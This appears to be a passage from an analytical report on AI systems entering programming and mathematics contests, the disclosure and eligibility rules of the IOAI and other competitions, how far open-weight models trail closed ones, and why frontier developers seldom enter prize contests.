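5. Within 30 minutes of the end of the day, the system writes a short report on each task for IOAI to publish later.

As in the programming contests, the standard machine limits only the code that the system submits, not the system itself.

The IOAI asks for much more disclosure in return. Entrants must declare whether a run used internet access, search tools, multiple agents, private tools, or prompts and software written by people. The IOAI also expects them to publish the run's time, cost in dollars, and number of input and output tokens, partly to break ties.

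Such declarations would have prevented a lot of guesswork about the 2025 ICPC finals. When OpenAI and Google announced their results on September 17, Willison (2025) could not tell whether the models had been able to run their own code. Ten days later, an OpenAI researcher confirmed that OpenAI's models had been able to.

The token counts would probably be more useful than the dollar costs. An internal model has no retail price, so its developer has to choose how to value the computing, as ARC Prize had to for o3-preview.

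### Who can win an award

IOAI gives its gold, silver and bronze awards only to open-weight or publicly available models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. A company that sells access to its model can therefore win without releasing the weights, which the ARC and AIMO prizes do not allow.

The rule would have excluded some of the best-known results of 2025. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the best model in the company's IOI system was the one that had reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, and OpenAI had not released it. IOAI applies its limit on internal models to whole systems, so OpenAI's ICPC system, which included an experimental model, would probably have been ineligible too.

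For the jury's check, the rules refer to reproducing a result, but in the questions and answers IOAI asks entrants for confidential execution traces. These are timestamped records of what the models read and wrote, the tools they used and the output of any code they ran. IOAI's *Rules & Format* allowed for clarifications before the event, so the request for traces may be a more detailed plan for the same check.

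A trace can show that a person stepped in or that the system found an answer on the web, provided the company hasn't altered the record. A repeat run tests whether the system can get a similar score again. It requires the company's software as well as its model, and scores normally vary somewhat between runs, as one AIMO entrant's repeated submissions showed.

Each organisation that enters may also nominate a juror, which gives entrants some influence over the jury. IOAI must approve the nominees, and its scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. IOAI promises to show traces only to the jurors assigned to check them, but it does not say whether a juror from one company may check a rival's entry, whose traces may contain trade secrets.

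### Percentiles and pseudonyms

IOAI's scoring makes the results hard to use for anything except comparing the AI entrants with each other, because it divides each score by the best AI score on that task. If the best system earns 40 points out of 100 and another earns 20, their adjusted scores are 100% and 50%. Raw scores of 90 and 45 would give the same percentages, so an outsider could not tell whether the task was easy or hard for the AI systems.

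IOAI then publishes only each entry's percentile, which also hides how far apart the scores were. Any comparison with the students comes from IOAI itself, "in bounded form". This protects the students from headlines about a machine that beat nearly all of them, but many readers want to know whether one did. We learn much more about OpenAI's system from its raw score at the IOI than we would from a percentile among a handful of AI entries.

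IOAI planned to publish the tasks and datasets within six weeks so anyone could try other models on them and compare the results with the official entries. That comparison would be difficult without the official entrants' raw scores.

A company cannot withdraw after taking part in either session, but once it has seen its percentiles, it has 48 hours to choose between its own name and a pseudonym. A pseudonymous entry stays on the leaderboard but cannot win a medal. If a company did badly, outsiders would see the result, unlike at the 2025 IMO, though they might not know which company it was.

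Under IOAI's rules, large companies can enter more than three models. IOAI treats each business unit of a company with over 500 full-time employees as a separate organisation if the unit has its own vice-president or equivalent, and gives Google DeepMind's departments as an example. A company with five such units could enter 15 systems, for €250,000 if it were not a sponsor. It could then put its name to the best and use pseudonyms for the rest. Nothing suggests that a company did this.

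It is unclear which companies took part. Before registration closed, IOAI said that several major AI labs had expressed interest, but they could do so through a non-binding form. The rules set a registration deadline of July 15, but IOAI later gave it as July 27. It scheduled the awards for the second half of September. The track's official pages do not name any entrants or give any results, so they provide no evidence that a frontier developer entered or that the jury reproduced a score.

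### Rules for the human contestants

Olympiad rules can keep students from using AI without mentioning it. The IOI's 2026 rules ban phones, computers and storage devices brought from outside, and any contact with the internet. Even a single "ping", which only checks whether another computer responds, can lead to disqualification. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) bar computers and communication devices from the exam room. They let deputy team leaders try the 2026 exam without counting as participants, but have no equivalent provision for AI systems. The public account of the IMO's 2026 procedure for AI comes mainly from a company that took part.

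The ICPC finals also take place in person, but OpenAI's team did not have to work within the students' restrictions.

AtCoder cannot control the room in the same way, because people enter its regular contests online. It banned mass-generated outputs in regular heuristic contests only a month before it let OpenAI's system compete at the World Tour Finals.

The two policies are compatible. In a regular contest, an entrant who uses a data centre can take a place from someone who doesn't have one. An AI system in a separate track takes nobody's place, so the organisers can allow more computing and focus on what the company may claim afterwards. The separation is weaker when a company reports where its system would have finished among the people, as OpenAI did at the IOI. IOAI tries to prevent this with rules that reserve any comparison with the students for IOAI itself.

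### What outsiders can check

The table compares the arrangements for AI systems. "None known" means no disclosure requirement is publicly known, though a company may have volunteered information.

| Contest | Required disclosure | Computing | Marking | Announcement | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI 2026 | Tools and human-written prompts; time, cost and tokens expected | No limit for the system; one graphics processor for its code | Kaggle's tests, then a jury check for awards | IOAI publishes percentiles after the jury's review | Rank among AI entries, the systems' own reports, and how public models do on the tasks |
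| IOI 2025, on site | The IOI asked for details of human interaction | Undisclosed | The IOI's tests | A week after the closing ceremony, with approval | Whether IOI staff back the claim of no human help |
| IOI 2025, online | The same | Undisclosed | The IOI's tests | The same | The reported score, but not the absence of human help |
| IMO 2026 | None known | The companies' own | IMO graders | Companies announced within days | Published proofs |
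| ICPC 2025 | None known | The companies' own | The ICPC's tests | Companies announced 13 days later | Published programs |
| AtCoder finals, 2025 and 2026 | None known | OpenAI's own | AtCoder's tests | Live | The standings during the contest, including a bad result |

Marking is the strongest part of all these arrangements, but it does not show how a system produced its answers. IOI staff can watch for human help on site, and IOAI's jury can look for it in the traces, but the public has to trust their reports.

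OpenAI could not hide a poor result at AtCoder because the standings were live, but they revealed little about its system. IOAI asked for far more information about each run but let companies hide their names. A contest could combine AtCoder's public standings with IOAI's disclosure rules, though companies might be less willing to enter it.

Organisers also have little power over a company that doesn't enter. The IOI's committee accepted that people would inevitably try AI on its problems after the contest, and objected mainly to AI systems competing at the same time as the students. A company that waits can use any hardware, choose its own graders and announce the result whenever it likes, but it cannot honestly call that result official.

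## How far open-weight systems trail closed ones

Contest winners build on open-weight models, so we can use their scores to judge the best existing systems only if we know how far those models trail closed ones. The usual measure is lag, the time between a closed system first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight system reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about four months on general benchmarks to about ten in research mathematics, where the open system had still not caught up.

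### The third AIMO Progress Prize

According to Nitarach, the best scores in AIMO's three contests rose from 29 to 34 to 46 out of 50, even though the problems got harder each time. The 46 is the top leaderboard score, and the order of the teams changed a good deal in the final ranking. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) reports that nobody reached the 47 needed for the largest award. Nakago works at Sakana AI and was on a team that entered.

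Many entrants used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the company had a large effect on the scores without entering. Nitarach averaged 39.3 with this model. With the same software and number of attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0. Giving it 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt then had less time.

Changing the instructions made much less difference. Nitarach prompted the model to start with small cases in some attempts, work backwards in others, and identify the type of problem first in others. None of this reliably beat eight attempts with the ordinary prompt. With a prompt to write code first, the model scored 41, but it scored 38 and 34 when Nitarach ran it again.

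Nakago's team tried to improve the model itself. The team found that extra training easily improved models of about 20 billion parameters, but that models above 100 billion were very difficult to improve with the mathematics datasets available to researchers. Nakago attributed this to a gap between frontier labs and the research community. The team eventually made its own dataset, which included worked solutions from stronger models.

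These results don't rule out that software around a model can help. Nitarach tested different prompts and numbers of attempts but always chose the answer by a vote, leaving open whether a better selection method would help. Nakago thinks selection was the main bottleneck, since gpt-oss-120b could usually find the right answer at least once in 20 attempts.

Who won also depended heavily on luck. The notebooks received the problems one at a time in random order and had to allot time to each. An entry could take a risk by accepting an early answer to a hard problem and saving the time for others. Suppose a cautious entry averages 42 with a standard deviation of 1, and a riskier one averages 41 with a standard deviation of 2. If scores are normally distributed, the cautious entry reaches 45 about once in 740 runs and the riskier one about once in 44. With hundreds of teams, the winner will probably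 be a risky entry that got lucky. In Nakago's example, four of 200 risky entries reach 45.

The top score of 46 is therefore probably a few points higher than the same entry would usually get. It is still within the range of o3-preview, which solved 43 to 47 of the second contest's problems in March 2025. On that rough comparison, contest entries took about a year to catch up. The true lag could be shorter, because the contest entries faced harder problems, or longer, because the top score benefited from luck.

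The contest's hardware accounts for some of that year, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 processors, and each AIMO entry had one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. The AIMO scores suggest about the same lag. An open-weight model with no limit on hardware should have a shorter one.

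### Why lag depends on the level

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures lag as the time between a new open-weight model and the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. In its June 2026 data, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The paper points out that 3.4 months is the lag at a score of 51. The lag at 60 could not be measured until an open-weight model reached that score.

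On ARC-AGI-2, contest entries led commercial models at 24% but trailed them at 91%. NVARC reached 24% about two weeks before any commercial model running without extra software. GPT-5.6 passed 91% about five months before ARC Prize released the 2026 contest results. The puzzle sets differ, so both gaps are approximate, but that can't explain such a large difference between them.

### Gold at the olympiad

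On the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), open-weight systems trail closed ones by four or twelve months, depending on whose marking of the proofs is required. Closed systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold level in July 2025, though the IMO confirmed only Google's score.

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 with open weights that November and reported that it had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. The company had trained one model to find faults in proofs, then used that model's marks to train another to write proofs. IMO coordinators did not mark DeepSeek's proofs, and the company published its results four months after the exam, when anyone could look up the solutions. Outsiders could run the model themselves, though, unlike OpenAI's.

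In July 2026, an NVIDIA system became the first open-weight system we know of to earn an officially marked gold-level score. The table shows how much the definition matters.

| What counts | First closed system | First open-weight system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score, any marking | July 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months |
| Gold-level score, marked by the IMO | July 2025 | July 2026 | 12 months |
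| Full marks, any marking | July 2026 | July 2026 | Days at most |
| Full marks, marked by the IMO | July 2026 | None yet | Unknown |

The third row relies on Deedy Das's LinkedIn report that Kimi K3 scored 42. The last row could change without another exam, because Xiaohongshu has promised to release the model that got full marks in 2026.

The twelve months in the second row partly reflect the IMO's annual schedule. A system that misses one exam has to wait a year for official marks, even if it becomes good enough a week later. The gold cutoff was also six points lower in 2026 than in 2025.

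Four months may be too short an estimate of the gap, because it relies on DeepSeek's own account of a run on an old exam. A gold-level claim also doesn't guarantee good results on other problems. Nitarach cites figures from AIMO's organisers for Nemotron-Cascade-2, a smaller NVIDIA model whose developers claimed gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO. In those figures, the model did worse than gpt-oss-120b on the third contest's problems, whether the models had one attempt or 100.

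Unofficial scores near the cutoff need particular care. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 30 on the 2026 problems for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. That score is only one point above the cutoff, and model graders had scored NVIDIA's proofs about two points too high.

For the public, there may have been no lag at gold level. In early December 2025, OpenAI had not released its gold-level system, and Google's was apparently still limited to selected testers. DeepSeekMath-V2 was probably the first gold-level system that anyone could use. Estimates of lag usually compare open models with the best closed model that people know about, which customers may not be able to buy.

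### How Epoch AI estimates the lag

Results from a single contest depend heavily on dates and marking, so Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. The gap varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

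For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI did the following for every day from January 1 to May 28:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It looked back for the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days since then.

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. To test whether a difference in scores was significant, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is generous because a model can be behind in 90% of the samples and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

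Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on the rule. The model scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it on April 20, 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 had not yet caught up, so its lag was at least five months. If the looser rule treats the two-point difference as noise, the lag was five months or less.

The gap in scores suggests that open-weight models will take longer than four months to catch up. Closed models led by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open-weight models improve at the same speed, they will need about that long to reach the level closed models had in May. The two figures are compatible because the four-month estimate measures how long ago closed models were roughly where open ones are now.

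Estimates for particular skills are mostly longer than four months:

| Published | What the models did | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

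The August estimate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Semafor reported it in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The other estimates come from Epoch AI.

The table doesn't establish that the lag doubled in a year. The later estimates cover narrower skills, and even the two general ones use different methods. The October 2025 estimate also had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four months.

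Epoch AI gives two reasons its May estimate of the lag could be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Companies also keep some of their best closed models to themselves, and the index can only include models with enough public results.

### First Proof's test on research mathematics

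First Proof, a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, avoided the first of these problems by using unpublished questions. For its third batch, mathematicians submitted problems from their own work that they had already solved, with proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof chose ten, in fields from geometry to statistics, and ran five AI systems on them between October 2 and 5, 2026. Each system had 24 hours, one try at each problem and no human help.

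About 30 experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave separate marks for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), each answer had two or three referees and counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

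The table combines those results with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main models | Web search | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

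Humanize was the only system with an open-weight model, and every answer it submitted had major errors. Reviewers also compared its work with that of older models and found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The lag was therefore nearly ten months at the time of the test, and the open system had still not caught up. First Proof (2026) concluded that the gap in research mathematics was substantially wider than Epoch AI's figure of four months.

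Higher spending does not fully explain the closed systems' higher score. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, while Humanize cost about $2,000. A larger budget did help ProofCouncil, which cost $1,888 and solved two more problems than Astra alone.

Ten problems is a small sample, but the lead of the best closed systems is too large to attribute to luck. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten and Humanize solved none. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen 1.6% of the time, by the same coin-toss calculation as for the AIMO test. Siege's lead of three problems could easily be chance, since the same calculation gives 25%. Humanize may still be able to solve some problems of this kind, because a system that could solve a quarter of them would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

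It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to Kimi K3 itself. Humanize ran without web search, which three of the closed systems had. Siege also lacked web search and still solved three problems, so the lack of search can't fully explain the failure. The software around the model may also have hurt. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four problems, three fewer than Astra solved without it. First Proof did not test Kimi K3 alone or Humanize with a closed model, and either test would have helped separate the model's effect from the software's.

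The test may also understate how far open-weight systems trail the best closed ones that existed. First Proof turned down offers to test AI companies' most advanced internal models for its second batch, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The third batch again used only publicly available models.

### Kimi K3 at the 2026 olympiads

The same model, Kimi K3, did extremely well on olympiad problems when *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a version of Humanize designed for olympiads. Zhengyang Zhang also led the team that entered Humanize in First Proof's test.

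In this version, a worker session writes a solution and a separate reviewer session looks for mistakes. The reviewer can't see the worker's reasoning, which makes it less likely to accept a mistake for the same reason the worker did. The worker must then fix every problem the reviewer found. The worker can also consult a collection of earlier proofs or chemistry notes. For mathematics, a computer checks the final proof in Lean.

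Zhang and colleagues compared this system with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which gives a model tools but no separate reviewer.

| Model and software | IMO problems solved, of 6 | Informatics, of 600 | Physics, of 30 | Chemistry, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 6 | 562 | 30 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Humanize | 6 | 600 | 30 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 with Codex | 4 | 400 | 30 | 65.0 |
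| Kimi K3 with Humanize | 6 | 600 | 30 | 97.1 |

Kimi K3 clearly trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on three of the four olympiads when both models used Codex. With Humanize, they were almost level, and Kimi K3 matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol's Codex scores on all four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that systematic feedback can make up for large differences between base models.

It can't do this for every model, because the model must be able to fix the mistakes the software finds. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four IMO problems with either software, and its informatics score rose only from 347 to 411 with Humanize. GLM-5.3 went from solving two IMO problems to four.

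None of these were official olympiad results. Codeforces, a programming website, ran the informatics programs on hidden tests. A language model marked the physics and chemistry answers using the official marking schemes, and people checked the marks. For the IMO, a solution counted only if Lean verified a formal proof, which is a stricter test of correctness than human marking. However, the system started from problems that Axiom Math had already translated into formal language.

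The runs also weren't held to an olympiad's time limits. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let Humanize work for 150 hours, and they acknowledge that Humanize uses more computing than a single agent session. The scores show what Kimi K3 can eventually solve with a lot of help from software, so they are a poor guide to how it would do under exam conditions.

### Why research problems show a larger gap

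Part of the reason is that olympiad scores have a maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six IMO problems without Humanize, so Humanize could not raise its score, while Kimi K3 could still gain two problems. First Proof's questions were hard enough to show a difference between the systems.

Checking is probably at least as important. When Lean rejects an olympiad proof, the system can try again. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, the system can still find it. This helps weaker models most, because they make more mistakes. On 50 university-level problems with Lean proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46 with Codex and Kimi K3 solved 4. With Humanize, they solved 50 and 47, although Zhang and colleagues call these results provisional.

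Research problems rarely come with a formal statement that someone else has checked. A system can write one itself, but it may then prove something slightly different from what the mathematician asked. Without a formal statement, it has to judge a proof in ordinary English, and a model that misses a mistake when writing a proof may miss it again when reviewing. Siege withheld answers to five of First Proof's problems and got three of the other five right, but Humanize submitted proofs with major errors despite the penalty for wrong answers.

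The chemistry scores suggest that formal checking doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Humanize raised Kimi K3's score there by 32 points without Lean. Review and reference notes must have helped, but the notes came from textbooks and earlier olympiad problems. Similar notes would be much harder to prepare for ten research problems in unfamiliar fields.

Longer proofs also magnify small differences in reliability, such as between a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time, if one wrong step ruins the proof.

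| Steps in the proof | Model with 99% reliable steps | Model with 95% reliable steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% |

The second model looks fairly close to the first on short proofs but almost useless on long ones. In real proofs, some steps are harder than others and models can correct some of their mistakes, but a 12-page research proof still has many more places to go wrong than a typical olympiad solution.

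Training data may widen the gap further. Developers can train models on decades of olympiad problems with published solutions, as the AIMO entrants did, but have much less material that resembles an unpublished research problem. This fits Epoch AI's observation that open-weight models do relatively badly on private benchmarks, though neither First Proof nor Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation directly.

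The closed models also differed between the two tests. The olympiad study compared Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, while First Proof used GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of the larger gap is therefore due to two months of progress at OpenAI, but that progress can't explain why reviewers placed Humanize's work below that of a model from the previous December.

First Proof plans another batch for January 2027 and will test open-weight and closed systems separately, to find out how the open ones fail. If the two groups get different problems, the results will be less useful for measuring the lag.

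## Explanations for the absence, tested against the cases

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not known to have said publicly why they stay out of contests like the ARC Prize and AIMO. Outsiders have to infer the reasons from the contest rules and from the other tests these companies take part in. Six explanations are plausible:

- The offline rule makes entry impossible for closed models.
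- Publishing costs more than the prize is worth. Winners have to give away their methods, which may be what keeps a leading developer ahead of its rivals.
- The prize money is tiny compared with what these companies spend.
- The computing limit hides their main advantage. A frontier developer can build very large models and run them for a long time, but a $50 allowance rules out both.
- Losing would be embarrassing. Nobody is surprised when a small team loses to OpenAI, but the reverse would make headlines.
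- The companies can get the same publicity elsewhere. A verified leaderboard score or an olympiad medal makes a better announcement than a contest win, and they can keep their code.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. One way to tell them apart is to see which companies took part in tests that removed some of the obstacles.

| Test | Closed models | What participants had to publish | Computing limit | Frontier developers known to have taken part |
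|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC and AIMO contests on Kaggle | Excluded | Code and methods; for AIMO, also data and parameters | One machine | None |
| ARC Prize's Verified Leaderboard | Allowed | Nothing | $10,000 a run | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI |
| IMO 2025 | Allowed | Nothing | None | Google officially, OpenAI unofficially |
| First Proof, first batch | Allowed | Nothing | None | OpenAI, Google |
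| First Proof, second batch | Allowed if public | Software around the model, outputs and logs | 24 hours | OpenAI |

### The offline rule and the publication terms

The four tests outside Kaggle let developers keep their weights and training methods secret, and at least one frontier developer took part in each. This fits both the offline and publication explanations but doesn't distinguish between them, because each test removed both obstacles.

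Of the four, the leaderboard is the weakest evidence. ARC Prize chooses which public models to test, so a score there doesn't mean the developer asked for one. Developers have to cooperate more actively when ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, as it did with o3-preview.

The offline rule can't be the whole explanation for the companies' absence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B are open-weight models that can run offline on contest machines, and other teams have done well with them. OpenAI and Google could have entered these models themselves, but neither is known to have done so.

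The publication terms might still deter developers. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish only the methods they developed themselves, so an outside team can use Gemma without knowing how Google trained it. If Google entered Gemma, the organisers could argue that the training methods were Google's own work and had to be published too. On that reading of the rule, which is not the only one, Google would have to disclose more than anyone else entering Gemma.

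There is also a simpler explanation, which is that outside teams already advertise these models for free.

MindsAI is the clearest case where publication alone made the difference. In 2024 it accepted the contest's other limits but gave up the prize rather than publish. There is also some second-hand evidence about the large companies. In Renshaw's *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), an online discussion from the week AIMO launched, Kevin Buzzard wrote that current and former DeepMind employees had said the suppression of results was "already happening a lot". Competition between the companies has only increased in the three years since.

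### First Proof with and without strict rules

First Proof is the most useful case because its rules changed between rounds. In February 2026, it posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them by any method. OpenAI and Google both took part. Together they at least partly solved eight problems, while the public solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

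Nobody could check how much people had helped. Google said no humans had intervened. OpenAI called its attempt "a fast sprint" and acknowledged that people had chosen the best of a few answers for some problems. It said it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous test with the organisers.

The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that they ran every system themselves and accepted only publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours for ten problems, with no token limit. First Proof could publish a system's code, outputs and logs, but the developer did not have to release the model's weights or explain how it was trained. A company could enter with just a public model and one prompt per problem.

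OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three systems came from academic teams, and Google and Anthropic stayed out.

Kaggle's rules alone don't easily explain Google's absence. Google could have entered a public Gemini model without releasing its weights or fitting it onto a small machine. A Princeton team did enter a system that relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it came last.

However, Google could not have entered its best mathematics system. According to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, the rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia, which is designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. First Proof had turned down companies' offers of internal models, so the absence was at least partly the organisers' choice, and some companies were willing to take part on different terms.

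Only one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered First Proof, but none of them ignored it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it unrestricted donations, and Abouzaid and colleagues were expecting money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

One explanation is that developers want to show their best system and lose interest when a test requires a weaker one. According to the statement Willison quotes, OpenAI had similarly declined the IMO's formal version because it didn't suit the company's work. But Google and Anthropic could also have stayed out of First Proof because they disliked giving up control of the run or didn't want to risk a poor public grade.

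ARC Prize's preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025 is another case where removing obstacles wasn't enough. One agent ran on GPT-4.1, so entrants could evidently use closed models, and only those who wanted a prize had to publish their code. None of the leading agents came from a frontier developer. The preview was small and short, though, so the companies may not have thought it worth their time.

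### Prize money and computing limits

ARC Prize offered $2 million across its three tracks in 2026, and AIMO has a $10 million fund. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of up to $205 billion for the year, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). At that rate, Alphabet would spend as much as ARC Prize offered in about five minutes, and as much as AIMO's fund in under half an hour.

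Jason Rute made the same point in the 2023 discussion. He expected most AI labs to keep to their own plans because "$10M isn't that much money". But a small first prize didn't keep OpenAI away from the AtCoder finals, and olympiads offer medals instead of money. The size of the prize explains why it can't outweigh a company's other objections to entering, such as having to publish a valuable method, but it doesn't explain why the company has those objections.

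The computing limit is harder to test as an explanation, because frontier developers have always had far more computing power outside Kaggle than a contest entry gets. ARC Prize has a looser limit, a $10,000 cap, but it reported a cost well over that for GPT-6 Astra's test on ARC-AGI-3. The organisers either made an exception or applied the cap in some other way.

A company that entered a small model would probably have a smaller lead. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's ARC-AGI-2 entry won what EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The best closed model scored less than five points higher, with a much larger budget. On a contest machine, a frontier developer might have only tied with Chen or lost. Contest limits on computing power are therefore a plausible explanation for the absence, but none of the cases isolates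 their effect.

### Embarrassment and publicity

OpenAI does not seem very afraid of losing in public. It lost to Psyho at AtCoder in 2025 on a live stream, then entered again the next year and won. In First Proof's second round, two of the three academic teams did better than OpenAI. The winning team, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven problems right and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The scores are ranges because some answers were borderline. Both teams that beat OpenAI had built their systems around ChatGPT, which must have made the result easier to accept.

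Staying out of a contest doesn't prevent unflattering comparisons. When NVARC won in 2025, NVIDIA compared its small model favourably with models from companies that had not entered.

Still, the evidence is mostly about OpenAI. Google and Anthropic may be more cautious, and any company can keep a bad unofficial result private. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence lets companies take a pseudonym after seeing their results, which suggests its organisers expected some to worry about a poor score.

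There is better evidence that developers want publicity. ARC Prize said organisations had been "eager to announce" their scores, and listed product launches and startup fundraising among the reasons. OpenAI also published an article disputing its ARC-AGI-3 score, which it would have had no reason to do if it did not care about the leaderboard.

In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes the workshop where mathematicians prepared the second round's problems. Gilbert had the impression that OpenAI wanted to "win" because it planned to go public in 2027, and that Google DeepMind hoped for a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits how the companies have announced their results.

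Other sources of publicity make a contest win less valuable but not worthless, since a company could have both a leaderboard score and a prize. Something else must make the prize not worth pursuing, perhaps the publication terms or just the staff time.

### Why NVIDIA enters

Prize money is negligible to a company as rich as NVIDIA, yet its employees won AIMO's second Progress Prize and the 2025 ARC Prize. The AIMO team directed its winnings to the company's charitable foundation, so it can't have entered for the money.

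NVIDIA's business probably explains a good deal. The company makes most of its money selling processors, and a published recipe for training a small model gives more people a reason to use them. Another company that copies the recipe may become an NVIDIA customer, whereas OpenAI would be helping its competitors if it published the training methods behind its best model.

NVIDIA also makes software for training models. In its article on the ARC win, it credits its NeMo tools and directs developers to the technical details. A contest win advertises such tools well because readers can inspect the code and try the method. NVIDIA has not said this is why it enters, but the article reads like marketing for both the software and the team.

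NVIDIA also risked revealing few secrets in these two contests. Both winning systems started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and NVIDIA releases its own Nemotron models openly.

Chips and open models can't fully explain why NVIDIA enters, because Google has both and is not known to have entered. The important difference may be that Google also sells access to Gemini, a leading closed model whose methods it wants to protect. NVIDIA's record supports the publication explanation, because NVIDIA loses little by publishing and does enter. But NVIDIA also has less reputation at stake, because few people expect it to have the world's best model. Its example therefore doesn't show whether secrecy or fear of embarrassment matters more to the other developers.

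### OpenAI and Google as contest hosts

OpenAI has no general objection to Kaggle or to prize contests. In August 2025 it launched a contest there with a $500,000 prize fund, four times the $125,000 that ARC Prize guaranteed that year. Entrants looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two new open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this model could run on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needed 80. That choice of model let many more people take part.

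Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones nobody had identified before. OpenAI was paying outsiders to find problems its own staff might have missed.

OpenAI ran another contest, the Parameter Golf Challenge, in March and April 2026. Under OpenAI's terms, an entry could be a public code submission with the model's weights, training log, supporting code and a short description of the method. This is close to what AIMO asks of its winners.

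A winning entrant gives away its ideas, and the host learns from them. OpenAI hosts contests but doesn't enter them, as you would expect if it wanted to protect its methods, though hosting also brings publicity and helps a company recruit.

Google is in a more unusual position because it owns Kaggle. The purchase gave it more direct access to the site's members, then about a million, according to Undark. If a Google team won a large prize on Kaggle, other entrants might suspect that it had seen the hidden problems. This could make the company reluctant to enter even if the rules allowed it.

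Google bars its staff from at least one of its own contests. In *Are subsidiaries of Alphabet (i.e. Verily) allowed to participate?*, an employee of Verily, another Alphabet company, asked about a contest for Gemini developers. The reply quoted a rule excluding employees of Google and its affiliates, along with their families and households. Because Google was running that contest, the rule doesn't show whether Google's employees can win an ARC or AIMO prize. Even if they can't, this would explain only Google's absence.

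### Which explanations fit best

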